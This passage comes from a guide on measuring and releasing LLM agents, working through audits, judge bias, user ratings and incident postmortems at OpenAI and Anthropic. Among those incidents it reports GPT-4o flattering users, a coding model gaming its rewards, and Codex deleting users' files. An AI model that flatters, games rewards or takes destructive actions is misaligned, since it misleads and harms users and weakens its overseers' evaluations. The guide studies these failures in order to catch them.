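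This method is attractive because a company can measure the error rates once and reuse them for every agent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) explains why reusing them is risky. It cites an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of true successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but an agent that produces longer runs would still get a score that is too low.

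In the paper's own partly simulated test with four agents, reusing one pair of error rates for the judge gave success rate estimates that were wrong by as much as 24.5 percentage points, and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Random audits of each agent's runs kept the bias below 0.3 points. Measuring the judge's errors separately for different kinds of run helped, but took many labels. With 48 combinations of run length, task type and tool use, the average error was still 7.7 points after 4,800 labels, compared with about 2 points for random audits of 12% of runs.

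The shop's 6-point correction has the same limitation. If the judge passes 88% of a new version's cases, subtracting 6 points gives an estimated success rate of 82%. But the new version might write more persuasive closing messages, causing the judge to overstate the success rate by 10 points, in which case the true rate is 78%. The shop needs a new audit to measure the judge's error on the new version.

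### Keeping the audit separate from training

The prediction-powered formula assumes that nobody fitted the score to the audit results used to correct it. In an extreme case, the shop might adjust its judge until its verdicts matched the auditors' on all 1,000 audited cases. The measured gap would be zero and the estimate would stay at 85%, with a margin of only 0.2 points, even if the judge overrated the other 99,000 cases as much as before.

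Using half the audit to train the judge and the other half to correct it would avoid this, but would leave only half the cases for each job. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a method that uses every audited case for both. The shop would divide its 1,000 audited cases into ten groups and train ten models, each on nine groups. It would measure each model's errors only on the group left out of its training, and average the ten models' predictions for the unaudited cases. In the paper's experiments, this gave narrower and more stable intervals than splitting the data once.

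### Predicting missing ratings at OpenHands

Chen and colleagues used prediction-powered estimation to study the satisfaction of real users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Their method, PULSE, estimates average satisfaction from the few ratings users give and predicted ratings for the other sessions. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users. Each time the agent stopped after a stretch of work, the chat displayed a request for a rating from one to five stars. The researchers averaged multiple ratings from the same session. Users rated 1,747 sessions, about 5% of the total, and the average was 4.07 stars.

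They predicted the missing ratings from 15 features. Two were the user's mood and number of messages, and eight described the agent's work, including the type of task and mistakes such as skipping tests or misunderstanding the request. The other five recorded actions such as pushing code to the project. A language model labelled nine of the features by reading the user's messages, and software extracted the rest from the log. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted ratings better than language models that read the whole session, but the correlation between its predictions and the real ratings was only 0.29.

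The researchers A/B tested three design choices: the underlying model, whether users saw the agent's plan, and a memory setting. The table gives the change in satisfaction with its 95% interval.

| Change | Ratings alone | With predicted ratings | Interval narrower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to +11.8) | +5.0% (+2.0 to +8.1) | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) | 26% |
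| Showing the plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to +10.9) | +3.1% (+1.4 to +4.9) | 65% |
| Changing the memory setting | +3.2% (−4.7 to +11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to +13.2) | 5.5% |

The intervals became 39.5% narrower on average. With predicted ratings, the preference for Claude Sonnet 4 over its predecessor and the benefit of showing the plan became statistically significant.

### Why the intervals are probably too narrow

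A correlation of 0.29 should make the intervals only about 4% narrower, even with 20 unrated sessions for every rated one. Narrowing them by 39.5% would require a correlation of about 0.8. The largest reductions, of 61.5% and 65%, would require about 0.95.

A comparison with logistic regression, a simpler method, makes the discrepancy clearer. Logistic regression's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the ratings and narrowed the four intervals by 3% to 6%, roughly what the formula predicts. The random forest was only slightly more accurate but narrowed them by up to 65%.

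The most likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues used the forest's predictions for the same ratings it was trained on. A random forest can nearly memorise its training data, so its errors on those ratings would be much smaller than its errors on new ones. They did measure the predictors' accuracy on held-out ratings, using a five-way version of the procedure described above. But they don't say whether they also used the held-out predictions to compute the intervals, so this explanation is an inference.

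The paper attributes the variation between tests to how well the predictor explains each test's sessions. This could explain some of the variation, but a predictor with an overall correlation of 0.29 is very unlikely to reach 0.95 in two of the four tests. The paper also describes a different statistical procedure for the ratings-only comparison, which could affect the widths, but the logistic regression results used the same comparison and show no such jump. The researchers plan to release anonymised features for each session, which should let others check.

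If the intervals were really only 4% narrower, the two newly significant results would probably no longer be significant. The preference for Claude Sonnet 4 over GPT-5 would remain, since it was already significant from ratings alone.

### Why volunteered ratings are a weak anchor

PULSE also assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. It compared the two groups on its 15 features, and the only moderate difference was that raters sent more messages. The effect size of 0.32 means a random rated session had more messages than a random unrated one about 66% of the time, ignoring ties. The other differences were small, which is only weak evidence against bias.

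In an A/B test, the version a user gets can also affect whether they rate it. Users sent an average of 13.5 messages per session with GPT-5 and 19.2 with Claude Sonnet 4. If disappointed GPT-5 users tended to leave before rating, the study would have underestimated the preference for Claude.

For the refund agent, the effect of using volunteers can be calculated. Among the 4,200 ratings in the earlier scenario where angry customers complain, 57% came from resolved cases. If the judge makes its usual errors on these cases, it will pass 71% of them, compared with 85% of all cases. The corrected estimate is then

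85% + (57% − 71%) = 71%.

This estimate is closer to the true 80% than the raw 57% is, because the judge's scores partly reflect that the rated cases went worse than average. But it is still 9 points too low, and the usual 95% margin would be only about 1.2 points, so the interval would miss the true rate. A random audit of 1,000 cases gives a wider interval that is very likely to contain the true rate.

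A random audit has two advantages over ratings. The shop knows each case's chance of being sampled because it set that chance itself, and its auditors can check what actually happened. PULSE's ratings are a reasonable basis for estimating satisfaction, but not for estimating how much of the work was correct.

### Directing extra audits to doubtful and costly cases

A random sample doesn't have to give every case the same chance. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, audit more of the cases where the score is likely to be wrong, then correct for having done so. If π is a case's probability of being audited and A is 1 if it was audited and 0 if not, the estimate is the average over all cases of

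f + (Y − f) × A / π.

Dividing by π is the same inverse weighting as for ratings, so each audited case stands for 1/π cases.

Perhaps the refund judge is much worse at long chats. In the table, it wrongly passes 3% of short chats and 28% of long ones, and wrongly fails 1% of short chats and 6% of long ones. The averages over all cases are still 8% and 2%. A uniform audit of 1,000 cases would include about 200 long chats, but the shop audits 400 of them.

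| | Short chats | Long chats |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Audited cases | 600 | 400 |
| Cases each audit represents | 133 | 50 |
| Wrong passes minus wrong fails in the audit | 18 − 6 = 12 | 112 − 24 = 88 |
| Excess passes among all cases | 1,600 | 4,400 |

The judge passed 6,000 too many cases, so the estimate is again 79%. The standard error falls from 0.98 to 0.85 points with the same number of audits. If the shop left out the weights, it would find 100 excess passes in 1,000 cases, subtract 10 points instead of 6, and report 75%.

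The benefit depends on knowing in advance where the score is wrong. In some of their experiments, Zrnic and Candès needed over 80% fewer labels than standard methods that don't use predictions. But in a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, a uniform audit had only 7.7% more variance than the best possible allocation. The refund judge's verdicts would be little help in predicting its errors, since it is right about 90.5% of the cases it passes and 87.5% of those it fails. The shop could start with a few hundred uniform audits to learn which cases the judge gets wrong, then use the remaining audits where they help most.

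Very small audit probabilities can make the estimate unstable. If an audit found a wrong pass in a case that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being selected, that case alone would lower the estimate by 10 points. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) finds that extreme probabilities and poor uncertainty scores can produce noisy estimates and wide intervals. Ma and Candès (2026) address this in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* by learning smoother allocation rules. A simple precaution is to set a minimum audit probability, such as half the uniform rate.

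Cases where mistakes are expensive are worth auditing more often, even if the judge handles them well. If 500 of the month's orders are worth more than $1,000, a uniform 1% audit would include only about five of them. The shop could instead audit 100 and count each one as five. This might not improve the estimate of the success rate much, but it would greatly improve the estimate of how much money the agent loses.

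If staff also want to read every complaint, the shop can give complaints an audit probability of 1, so that each represents only itself. Cases that staff pick by hand can't be weighted, because nobody knows how likely each one was to be picked. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026) shows that standard assumptions fail when people choose which outputs to review in this way.

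An exact record of some failures can be more useful than an unreliable verdict on every case. The ledger already shows that about 12,000 refunds never arrived or were too small, so those cases need no audit. If the shop counts them as failures and uses all 1,000 audits on the other 88,000 cases, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points, even without a judge.

### Protecting the audit from mistakes

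These formulas treat the auditors' verdicts as correct. If staff missed half of the 5,000 wrong refusals, the estimate would be about 2.5 points too high, and the margin of error would not reflect this. The shop can have a second person check some of the audited cases and discuss any disagreements with the first auditor.

Auditors should also decide before seeing the judge's verdict. In one test in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a language-model judge used tools to confirm that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database. It scored the run 0.99 when it was shown no earlier opinion, but 0.70, a fail, after reading a false warning from a supposed expert. This is evidence about models, but people may also defer to an earlier verdict.

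The shop should fix the size of the audit before starting. If staff recalculate the margin after every case and stop when the result looks convincing, they are more likely to stop on a lucky or unlucky streak. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues with up to 3,000 cases, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of trials. A confidence sequence, a wider type of interval designed for repeated checks, did so in 99.5%. It is useful when the shop needs to look at results as they arrive.

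### Why one blended score hides trade-offs

The prediction-powered estimate combines several kinds of evidence about one quantity, the share of cases the agent resolves, while a composite score combines different quantities, such as satisfaction, test results and resolved cases. An audit can't show that a composite is too high or too low, because there is no true value to compare it with.

For example, the shop might average three percentages.

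| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release test score | 82% | 84% |
| Thumbs-up share | 84% | 92% |
| Live cases resolved | 80% | 73% |
| Average | 82% | 83% |

The composite improves even though the new version fails 7,000 more customers a month. With equal weights, one extra point of thumbs-up offsets 1,000 unresolved cases, a trade the shop would probably reject if someone stated it openly. Different weights would change the trade, but the average still would not show that one was made.

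Even a single measure can hide differences between tasks. Chen and colleagues compared users' ratings with scores on seven coding benchmarks, each matched to a similar group of tasks on OpenHands. The table shows the change from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5.

| Task group | Change in user ratings | Change in benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing automated build and test failures | +24.1% | +28.9% |
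| Fixing problems in existing code | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Testing code | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described problems | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

GPT-5 did better on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 in four of the seven task groups. The overall fall in satisfaction of about 7% would be a poor guide for a team that mainly repairs failed builds, because users liked GPT-5 much better for that task. The estimates for single groups are less certain than the overall one because each uses only some of the ratings.

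The paper reports a negative correlation between the two sets of changes, given as −0.18 in its table and −0.11 in its text. But the table's seven pairs of figures have a correlation of about +0.30. With only seven pairs, none of these values is distinguishable from zero, so the comparison can't show whether benchmarks generally predict ratings. It does show large disagreements in particular groups, especially for writing code from scratch.

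In the same test, users pushed code in 45% of the GPT-5 sessions and 61% of the Claude sessions, which fits GPT-5's lower ratings. However, signs that the agent had misunderstood the request appeared in 18% of GPT-5 sessions and 28% of Claude sessions. GPT-5 may have understood users better, or its users may have left before complaining, since misunderstandings were labeled from users' messages. A composite score would average these measures and hide the conflict between them, which is a reason to investigate.

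A single score is still convenient when a developer has to sort through hundreds of prompts automatically. In that case, it helps to keep the separate results and set a minimum for each component, so that friendlier messages can't compensate for missing refunds. For the live agent, the shop can get several of these results from one audit. If auditors find 30 improper refunds among 1,000 randomly chosen cases, the estimated rate is 3%, give or take about one percentage point, and the same cases can also provide rates for wrong refusals and missing payments.

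## What to do when ratings, evaluations and logs disagree

Ratings, evaluations and logs measure different things, so they can disagree even when all of them are correct. But a disagreement can also be the first sign of a fault. OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 each published an account of a fault that most of the company's evidence had not shown.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is a chat model rather than an agent, but OpenAI reviewed updates to it with similar evidence. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company ran automated evaluations of skills such as maths and coding, ran safety evaluations, had experienced staff talk to each new version, and A/B tested promising versions on a small number of users. The A/B tests compared thumbs ratings, preferences between answers, and how people used ChatGPT.

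For the April update to ChatGPT, engineers built many versions and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that one of these, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off because it flattered users extravagantly and went too far to keep them talking.

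Accounts of this warning differ. According to OpenAI, its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them, and some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process to confirm the testers' impression. Its researchers were still working on one, although Anthropic had developed its own in 2022.

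OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few people's subjective judgement, and chose the test results. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users immediately complained about its absurd flattery. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

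The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured whether users were pleased, and OpenAI had trained the model partly to please raters by adding thumbs ratings as a reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Cursor's coding model similarly learned to earn rewards without doing better work.

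Restoring the previous version only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the restored version, from late March, was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. An A/B test that compares a new version with the previous one can't reveal a fault that both share.

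Some of the consequences may have been serious. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. Some of these cases occurred outside the few days when HH was in use, and we can't tell from such reports how many would have happened with a less flattering model.

In the week of the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. On 2 May, it committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also started adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. But usage remained a target. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked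 to a memo that called for 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In the second case, Claude Code users complained for weeks while Anthropic's own tests showed little wrong. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In use | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
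| Bug that kept discarding Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 sessions that had once been idle for over an hour |
| Prompt line limiting the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers or acts. Anthropic lowered the default to medium because users had complained that Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. A pop-up told users about the change. They soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, but most left the setting at medium, even after Anthropic made it easier to find.

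Anthropic began investigating in early March. At first it had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. According to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude* (2026), she argued that since February Claude had been reasoning less, giving up on tasks sooner, and editing code before doing enough research.

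Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed her main conclusion. He said on Hacker News that a recent change hid Claude's reasoning from saved transcripts without reducing it, which had probably affected her analysis. He also called the new default effort level a "sweet spot" for most users. In another post, he reported reading five transcripts whose ID numbers a user had given him. These sessions had all used high effort, so the new default couldn't explain their errors. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it made facts up.

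Complaints continued after Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April and fixed the bug on 10 April. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a research manager at Microsoft who found Claude Code sloppy even at maximum effort. On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 together with the length limit, an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in the final answer. Anthropic removed the limit four days later, after tests linked it to worse coding.

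The company published its account on 23 April and reset all subscribers' usage limits. By then, many users had lost trust in the company. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

The three changes may not fully explain the decline, which Laurenzo dated to February, before the first change. On 9 February, Anthropic had introduced a feature that let Opus 4.6 adjust how long it reasoned. Cherny suspected this feature was at fault in the five transcripts, but the company's final account doesn't mention it.

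### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic's evaluations showed that lower effort meant slightly less intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. The company decided the trade was worth it, but later called this the wrong choice. A small drop in the average can also hide a large drop on hard tasks. If 90% of tasks are easy enough to succeed at either setting, and success on the other 10% falls from 70% to 50%, the average drops by only 2 points. People who use the agent mainly for hard tasks will notice a much larger decline.

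The bug came from an attempt to save users time and money when they returned to an old session. Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, but it did so again on every later turn, so Claude carried on working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by employees all failed to catch the bug.

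Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested a public build. Finding the cause took over a week.

Anthropic described sessions left idle for an hour as a corner case. But Willison (2026), a software developer, had 11 of them open when he read this and estimated that he worked more in such sessions than in new ones. A test suite that starts every task in a new session would not include idle ones.

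Before releasing the length limit, Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no decline in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and a few of many evaluations should be expected to fall by chance, but the same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. A small evaluation would probably have missed a change of this size, since a similar comparison for the refund agent needed about 1,100 tasks.

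The complaints seemed to contradict each other because the changes affected different users at different times. Anthropic also announced on 26 March, the day the bug appeared, that subscribers would use up their session limits faster at busy times. The bug probably drained users' limits too, so someone investigating complaints about limits could have attributed them to the announced change and looked no further.

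The faults were in the harness, so developers who reached Claude directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, and an evaluation of the model alone would have missed them. Anthropic has since promised to have more employees use the exact public version, to run broad evaluations of every prompt change on each model, and to release risky changes gradually.

### What different disagreements suggest

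The table gives starting points for four common disagreements. Several causes can be present at once.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings up, outcomes flat | Friendlier wording; different people rating; training on ratings | Compare who rated before and after, and how they rated failed cases | A/B test with audited outcomes and a random sample of customers asked for ratings |
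| Evaluations up, outcomes down | Harder live tasks; tuning on the test; a grader that checks too little; a live version that differs from the tested one | Compare live results for the same kinds of task, then test the live version on recent cases | A/B test with audited outcomes |
| Complaints up, all else flat | More users; higher expectations; a fault affecting few cases; a fault no test covers | Count complaints per case by version and type of use, and read the most specific ones | A failure that staff can reproduce and that stops when they reverse a change |
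| Logs worse, ratings flat | A logging change; harder tasks; failures users can't see; too few ratings | Compare the log with the system of record | Audits of random cases from before and after the decline |

The second pattern can appear even if the agent didn't get worse. In METR's study *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. If a company's evaluation also passes unacceptable work, developers can raise the score by improving what the tests check while the rest of the work stays the same or gets worse.

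In the fourth pattern, ratings may stay flat because nobody is watching closely. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a user as saying that people notice a drop in quality when they work with an agent directly, but that in automated workflows the drop can stay hidden until several tasks later.

### The order of the checks

A company can save time by checking the measurements first, then the mix of tasks, then versions and groups of users, then the grader, and only then concluding that the agent itself has changed. The early checks are usually quick, and an error in the measurements would make all the later results unreliable. If customers may be losing money, the company should go back to the old version before it investigates.

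Checking the measurements means asking whether each number still measures what it did before. The shop might have moved its rating button, renamed a log field, or compared ten-day-old cases with thirty-day-old ones. Such changes can be hard for an outsider to identify. In the files Laurenzo analyzed, hidden reasoning could look like missing reasoning. But hiding the reasoning wouldn't remove tool calls from a transcript, so it can't easily explain her finding that Claude read fewer files before editing.

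The next step is to check that the results being compared cover the same tasks. On 12 April, the developers of a test called BridgeBench announced that the accuracy of Opus 4.6 had fallen by 15 points, and many people took this as proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first result covered six tasks and the second covered 30. On the six tasks in both, the score had dropped from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be chance.

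A changed mix can also cause real trouble for users even if the agent stays the same. In autumn 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex, although its main product measures and employees' own use had shown no problem. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that more sessions were so long that Codex had to replace the conversation with a summary, and evaluations confirmed that it did worse after each summary. Users were also connecting more external tools to it.

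After that, the company should break the results down by version, hardware, type of customer and way of using the agent. Suppose a bug affects only customers who return to a refund chat after more than an hour. They make up 5% of cases, and their success rate falls from 80% to 50%. The agent now fails 1,500 more customers a month, but its overall success rate falls only to 78.5%, a change that an audit of 1,000 cases could easily miss. If 9% of customers with failed cases complain, those complaints rise from 1,800 to 1,935 overall and from 90 to 225 in the affected group. An audit of 200 cases from that group would show a success rate of about 50%, give or take 7 points, which is clearly below 80%.

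Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a case like this from 2025. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Even if all of these had failed, the average success rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. On 29 August, an unrelated change to how Anthropic spread requests between servers made the error more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Users sent to a wrong server were likely to be sent there again, so some had very poor service while others noticed nothing. The evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

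A breakdown can also point to a cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models had an odd habit of mentioning goblins. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as without it. This led the researchers to a reward used in training that personality, which favoured answers that mentioned creatures. The habit had also spread to responses without the personality, so removing the option alone would not have been enough to end it.

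If the results still disagree, the company should test the grader. The shop can run its current LLM judge on last month's saved transcripts. If the judge passed 85% of them last month and passes 90% now, the judge has changed, perhaps because its provider updated the model. Staff should also read some runs that passed and look for problems the grader doesn't check. OpenAI's existing evaluations may have been accurate about maths and safety, but none of them covered flattery.

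Any disagreement that remains is probably due to a real change in the agent, and the best test is to reverse one suspected change for a random half of cases. A single reversal can mislead when there are several faults. For example, someone whose Claude Code session had been idle for an hour could still have had problems on 8 April, after Anthropic restored high effort, because a separate bug affecting idle sessions hadn't been fixed. Those problems wouldn't have shown that the lower effort setting was harmless.

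### Whether to trust the users

Companies shouldn't settle every disagreement by trusting their users. Doing so would have helped in the Claude Code incident, since users noticed a decline before Anthropic could reproduce it. But when OpenAI released HH, it wrongly decided that approval from users in the A/B test outweighed its own experts' doubts.

The rule is also ambiguous within each incident, because users disagreed with each other. Anthropic lowered the effort setting because some users disliked long delays, then restored it because others wanted better answers. Users in OpenAI's A/B test liked HH, but complaints from other users helped get it withdrawn within days. A company following the rule would still have to decide which users to trust.

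Waves of complaints can also be false alarms. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* describes a wave in 2024 that Anthropic investigated without finding a widespread problem. Companies have an interest in finding nothing, so this doesn't prove the users wrong. But complaints might also rise because people get used to a tool that once amazed them and start to notice its flaws, a theory mentioned in Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026).

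### Specific reports and general approval

Specific user reports that others can check are more useful than general approval or disapproval. A thumbs-up rate doesn't show what pleased people, and it may rise because of the fault the company needs to find. A good report includes the request, what the agent did, what it should have done, the time and the agent's version. Staff can then look up the run or repeat the request, and may find that the user was mistaken.

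Anthropic said it was ultimately able to find and fix the three problems because users sent feedback through the product or posted reproducible examples. Reports can also give engineers evidence they couldn't otherwise see. In the 2025 incident, Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware it had run on. They were soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. Among other things, they found slightly worse performance on some older hardware and a bug, affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions, that could make Codex switch languages mid-sentence.

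Users often notice a real problem but misjudge its cause. Many suspected that Anthropic was deliberately weakening Claude to save computing power. The company denied this and traced the complaints to specific faults. Users' own experiments are also hard to interpret. When Cherny suggested a setting that might stop Claude from skipping its reasoning, one user replied that it made a huge difference and another that the results were as poor as before.

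One failure doesn't show that an agent has got worse, because results vary from run to run. If a customer reports that the new refund agent misread her discount code, the shop can run her request 20 times on each version. Suppose the old version fails 4 times and the new one 12 times. If the two versions were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would occur only about 2% of the time. The shop should use the same starting data for every run and, if the fault depends on a long break or an old conversation, recreate that too.

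Reports are particularly valuable for rare but serious failures. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its GPT-5.6 model had unexpectedly deleted files. An OpenAI engineer quoted by Willison said this mostly happened when users had given Codex full access without its usual protections. While trying to set up a temporary folder, the model would delete the user's home folder by mistake. So few cases would hardly change an average rating or success rate, but the loss could be severe for the people affected.

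A detailed report can also succeed where a broad investigation failed. OpenAI's Codex review ended on 31 October 2025 without finding one large cause. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026), a fault introduced a month earlier was still in the software. On 8 January 2026, the user johnzfitch reported the fault with its cause, a way to reproduce it and measurements of its effect, and says it was fixed the next day.

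Even a completely accurate report of a failure doesn't show how common the failure is. If the shop confirms that the agent misreads one discount code, it still has to search its log for other orders with that code and audit a random sample of them to estimate how many customers received the wrong refund.

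## Deciding on a release and watching it afterwards

The shop should write down its conditions for releasing a new version of its refund agent before any results arrive. It should then test the version, give it to a small random share of customers, and widen that share only while the outcomes meet the conditions. Suppose the new version runs on a cheaper model. In return for the savings, the shop would accept a fall of at most 1 percentage point in the agent's success rate.

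### Fixing the rule in advance

Someone who sees the results before choosing how to judge them can usually find some measure on which the new version did better. Spotify avoids this by fixing a decision rule before each A/B test (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024, *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*). The rule uses four kinds of measure, which the shop could adapt as follows.

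| Kind | Purpose | Refund agent | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | What the change should improve | Cost per case | Clearly lower |
| Guardrail | What may get only slightly worse | Cases resolved | 95% interval excludes a loss of more than 1 point |
| Deterioration | What should not get worse | Improper refunds, double payments | No clear rise |
| Quality | Whether the test itself worked | Cases per version | Close to the planned split |

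The quality check is easy to overlook. If the shop planned 5,000 cases per version but has records of only 4,700 for the new one, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The new version may be crashing before it writes to the log. If it resolved 80% of the recorded cases and failed all 300 missing ones, its true success rate is about 75%.

Adding guardrails makes a good version less likely to pass them all. If a harmless version has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it passes all five only 33% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore recommend planning for a higher chance of passing each one, which takes more cases. With five guardrails, a 96% chance on each keeps the overall chance above 80%.

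Small losses can also add up. If each release may score 1 point lower than the one before, ten releases could lose 10 points without breaking the rule. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) proposes comparing every candidate with a fixed reference version and testing any replacement for that reference separately. If the reference becomes unavailable because the provider retires its model, the shop should at least keep a running total of the losses it has accepted.

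The rule should cover everything that can change the agent's behaviour. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of research, counts prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies as possible parts of a release. A developer who edits one line of the prompt halfway through the test has created a new version, and the earlier results may not apply to it.

### What each kind of evidence can decide

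A failed evaluation should be enough to block a release, but a good score should only allow the live test to begin. The rule for passing the regression set needs to allow for luck. For example, the shop could rerun each failed task 20 times and require at least 18 successes. An agent that succeeds at a task 99% of the time would almost always pass this check, but one whose success rate had dropped to 70% would pass only about 4% of the time.

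A release may be blocked because a test is wrong. At Zapier, which makes software for automating office work, models that developers considered stronger scored worse on internal tests. Wilinski and Balocco (2025) explain in *Turning Fails into Features* that many tests required the same next step the old model had taken, so a model could fail by choosing another valid step. The shop should read the failures before it rejects a version. If a test is wrong, staff should correct it and rerun it on both versions.

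There is little evidence on how well automatic gates work. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports that one gate approved 36 of 38 evaluation runs and rejected the first two. No approved build failed the gate in a later run during the four-week study. These results show that the gate's decisions were stable, but they don't show that users got better results from the builds it approved.

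The shop should decide whether to widen the release based on audited or recorded outcomes. Ratings, complaints and experts' unease can justify a hold, in which the new version's share stays the same while a named person investigates by a set date. This gives the shop time to find evidence without letting one person's impression decide the release. OpenAI had no such step in April 2025, when its testers thought an update to GPT-4o felt off but users in the A/B test liked it.

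*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a similar rule for three groups of tests, each of which produces a verdict of promote, hold or roll back. Any rollback verdict blocks the release, three promote verdicts allow it, and any other combination goes to staff. In the system the paper describes, only one group works as an automatic gate, and people use the other two when they decide by hand.

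### Releasing in steps

A possible schedule for the refund agent is below. The shop should assign versions by customer, so that someone who writes again about the same refund gets the same version.

| Stage | Share of new cases | Cases on the new version | What staff check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | None | None | Regression set, reserve set, staged fraud attempts |
| Three days | 1% | 100 | Every transcript and payment |
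| Thirty days | 5% | 5,000 | Tool errors daily, final outcomes thirty days after each request |
| One week | 25% | About 5,800 | The same, plus types of customer that were rare before |
| Afterwards | 100% | All | Monthly audit |

The tests recommended in published advice are often much shorter. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a new prompt 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, and *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) gives 10% as an example. With 5% of the shop's traffic, 48 hours yields about 330 cases. Even if the shop knew the outcome of every case, the margin of error would be more than 4 points, and many failed payments would not have appeared yet. A test this short can detect a broken refund tool but not a loss of 1 or 2 points.

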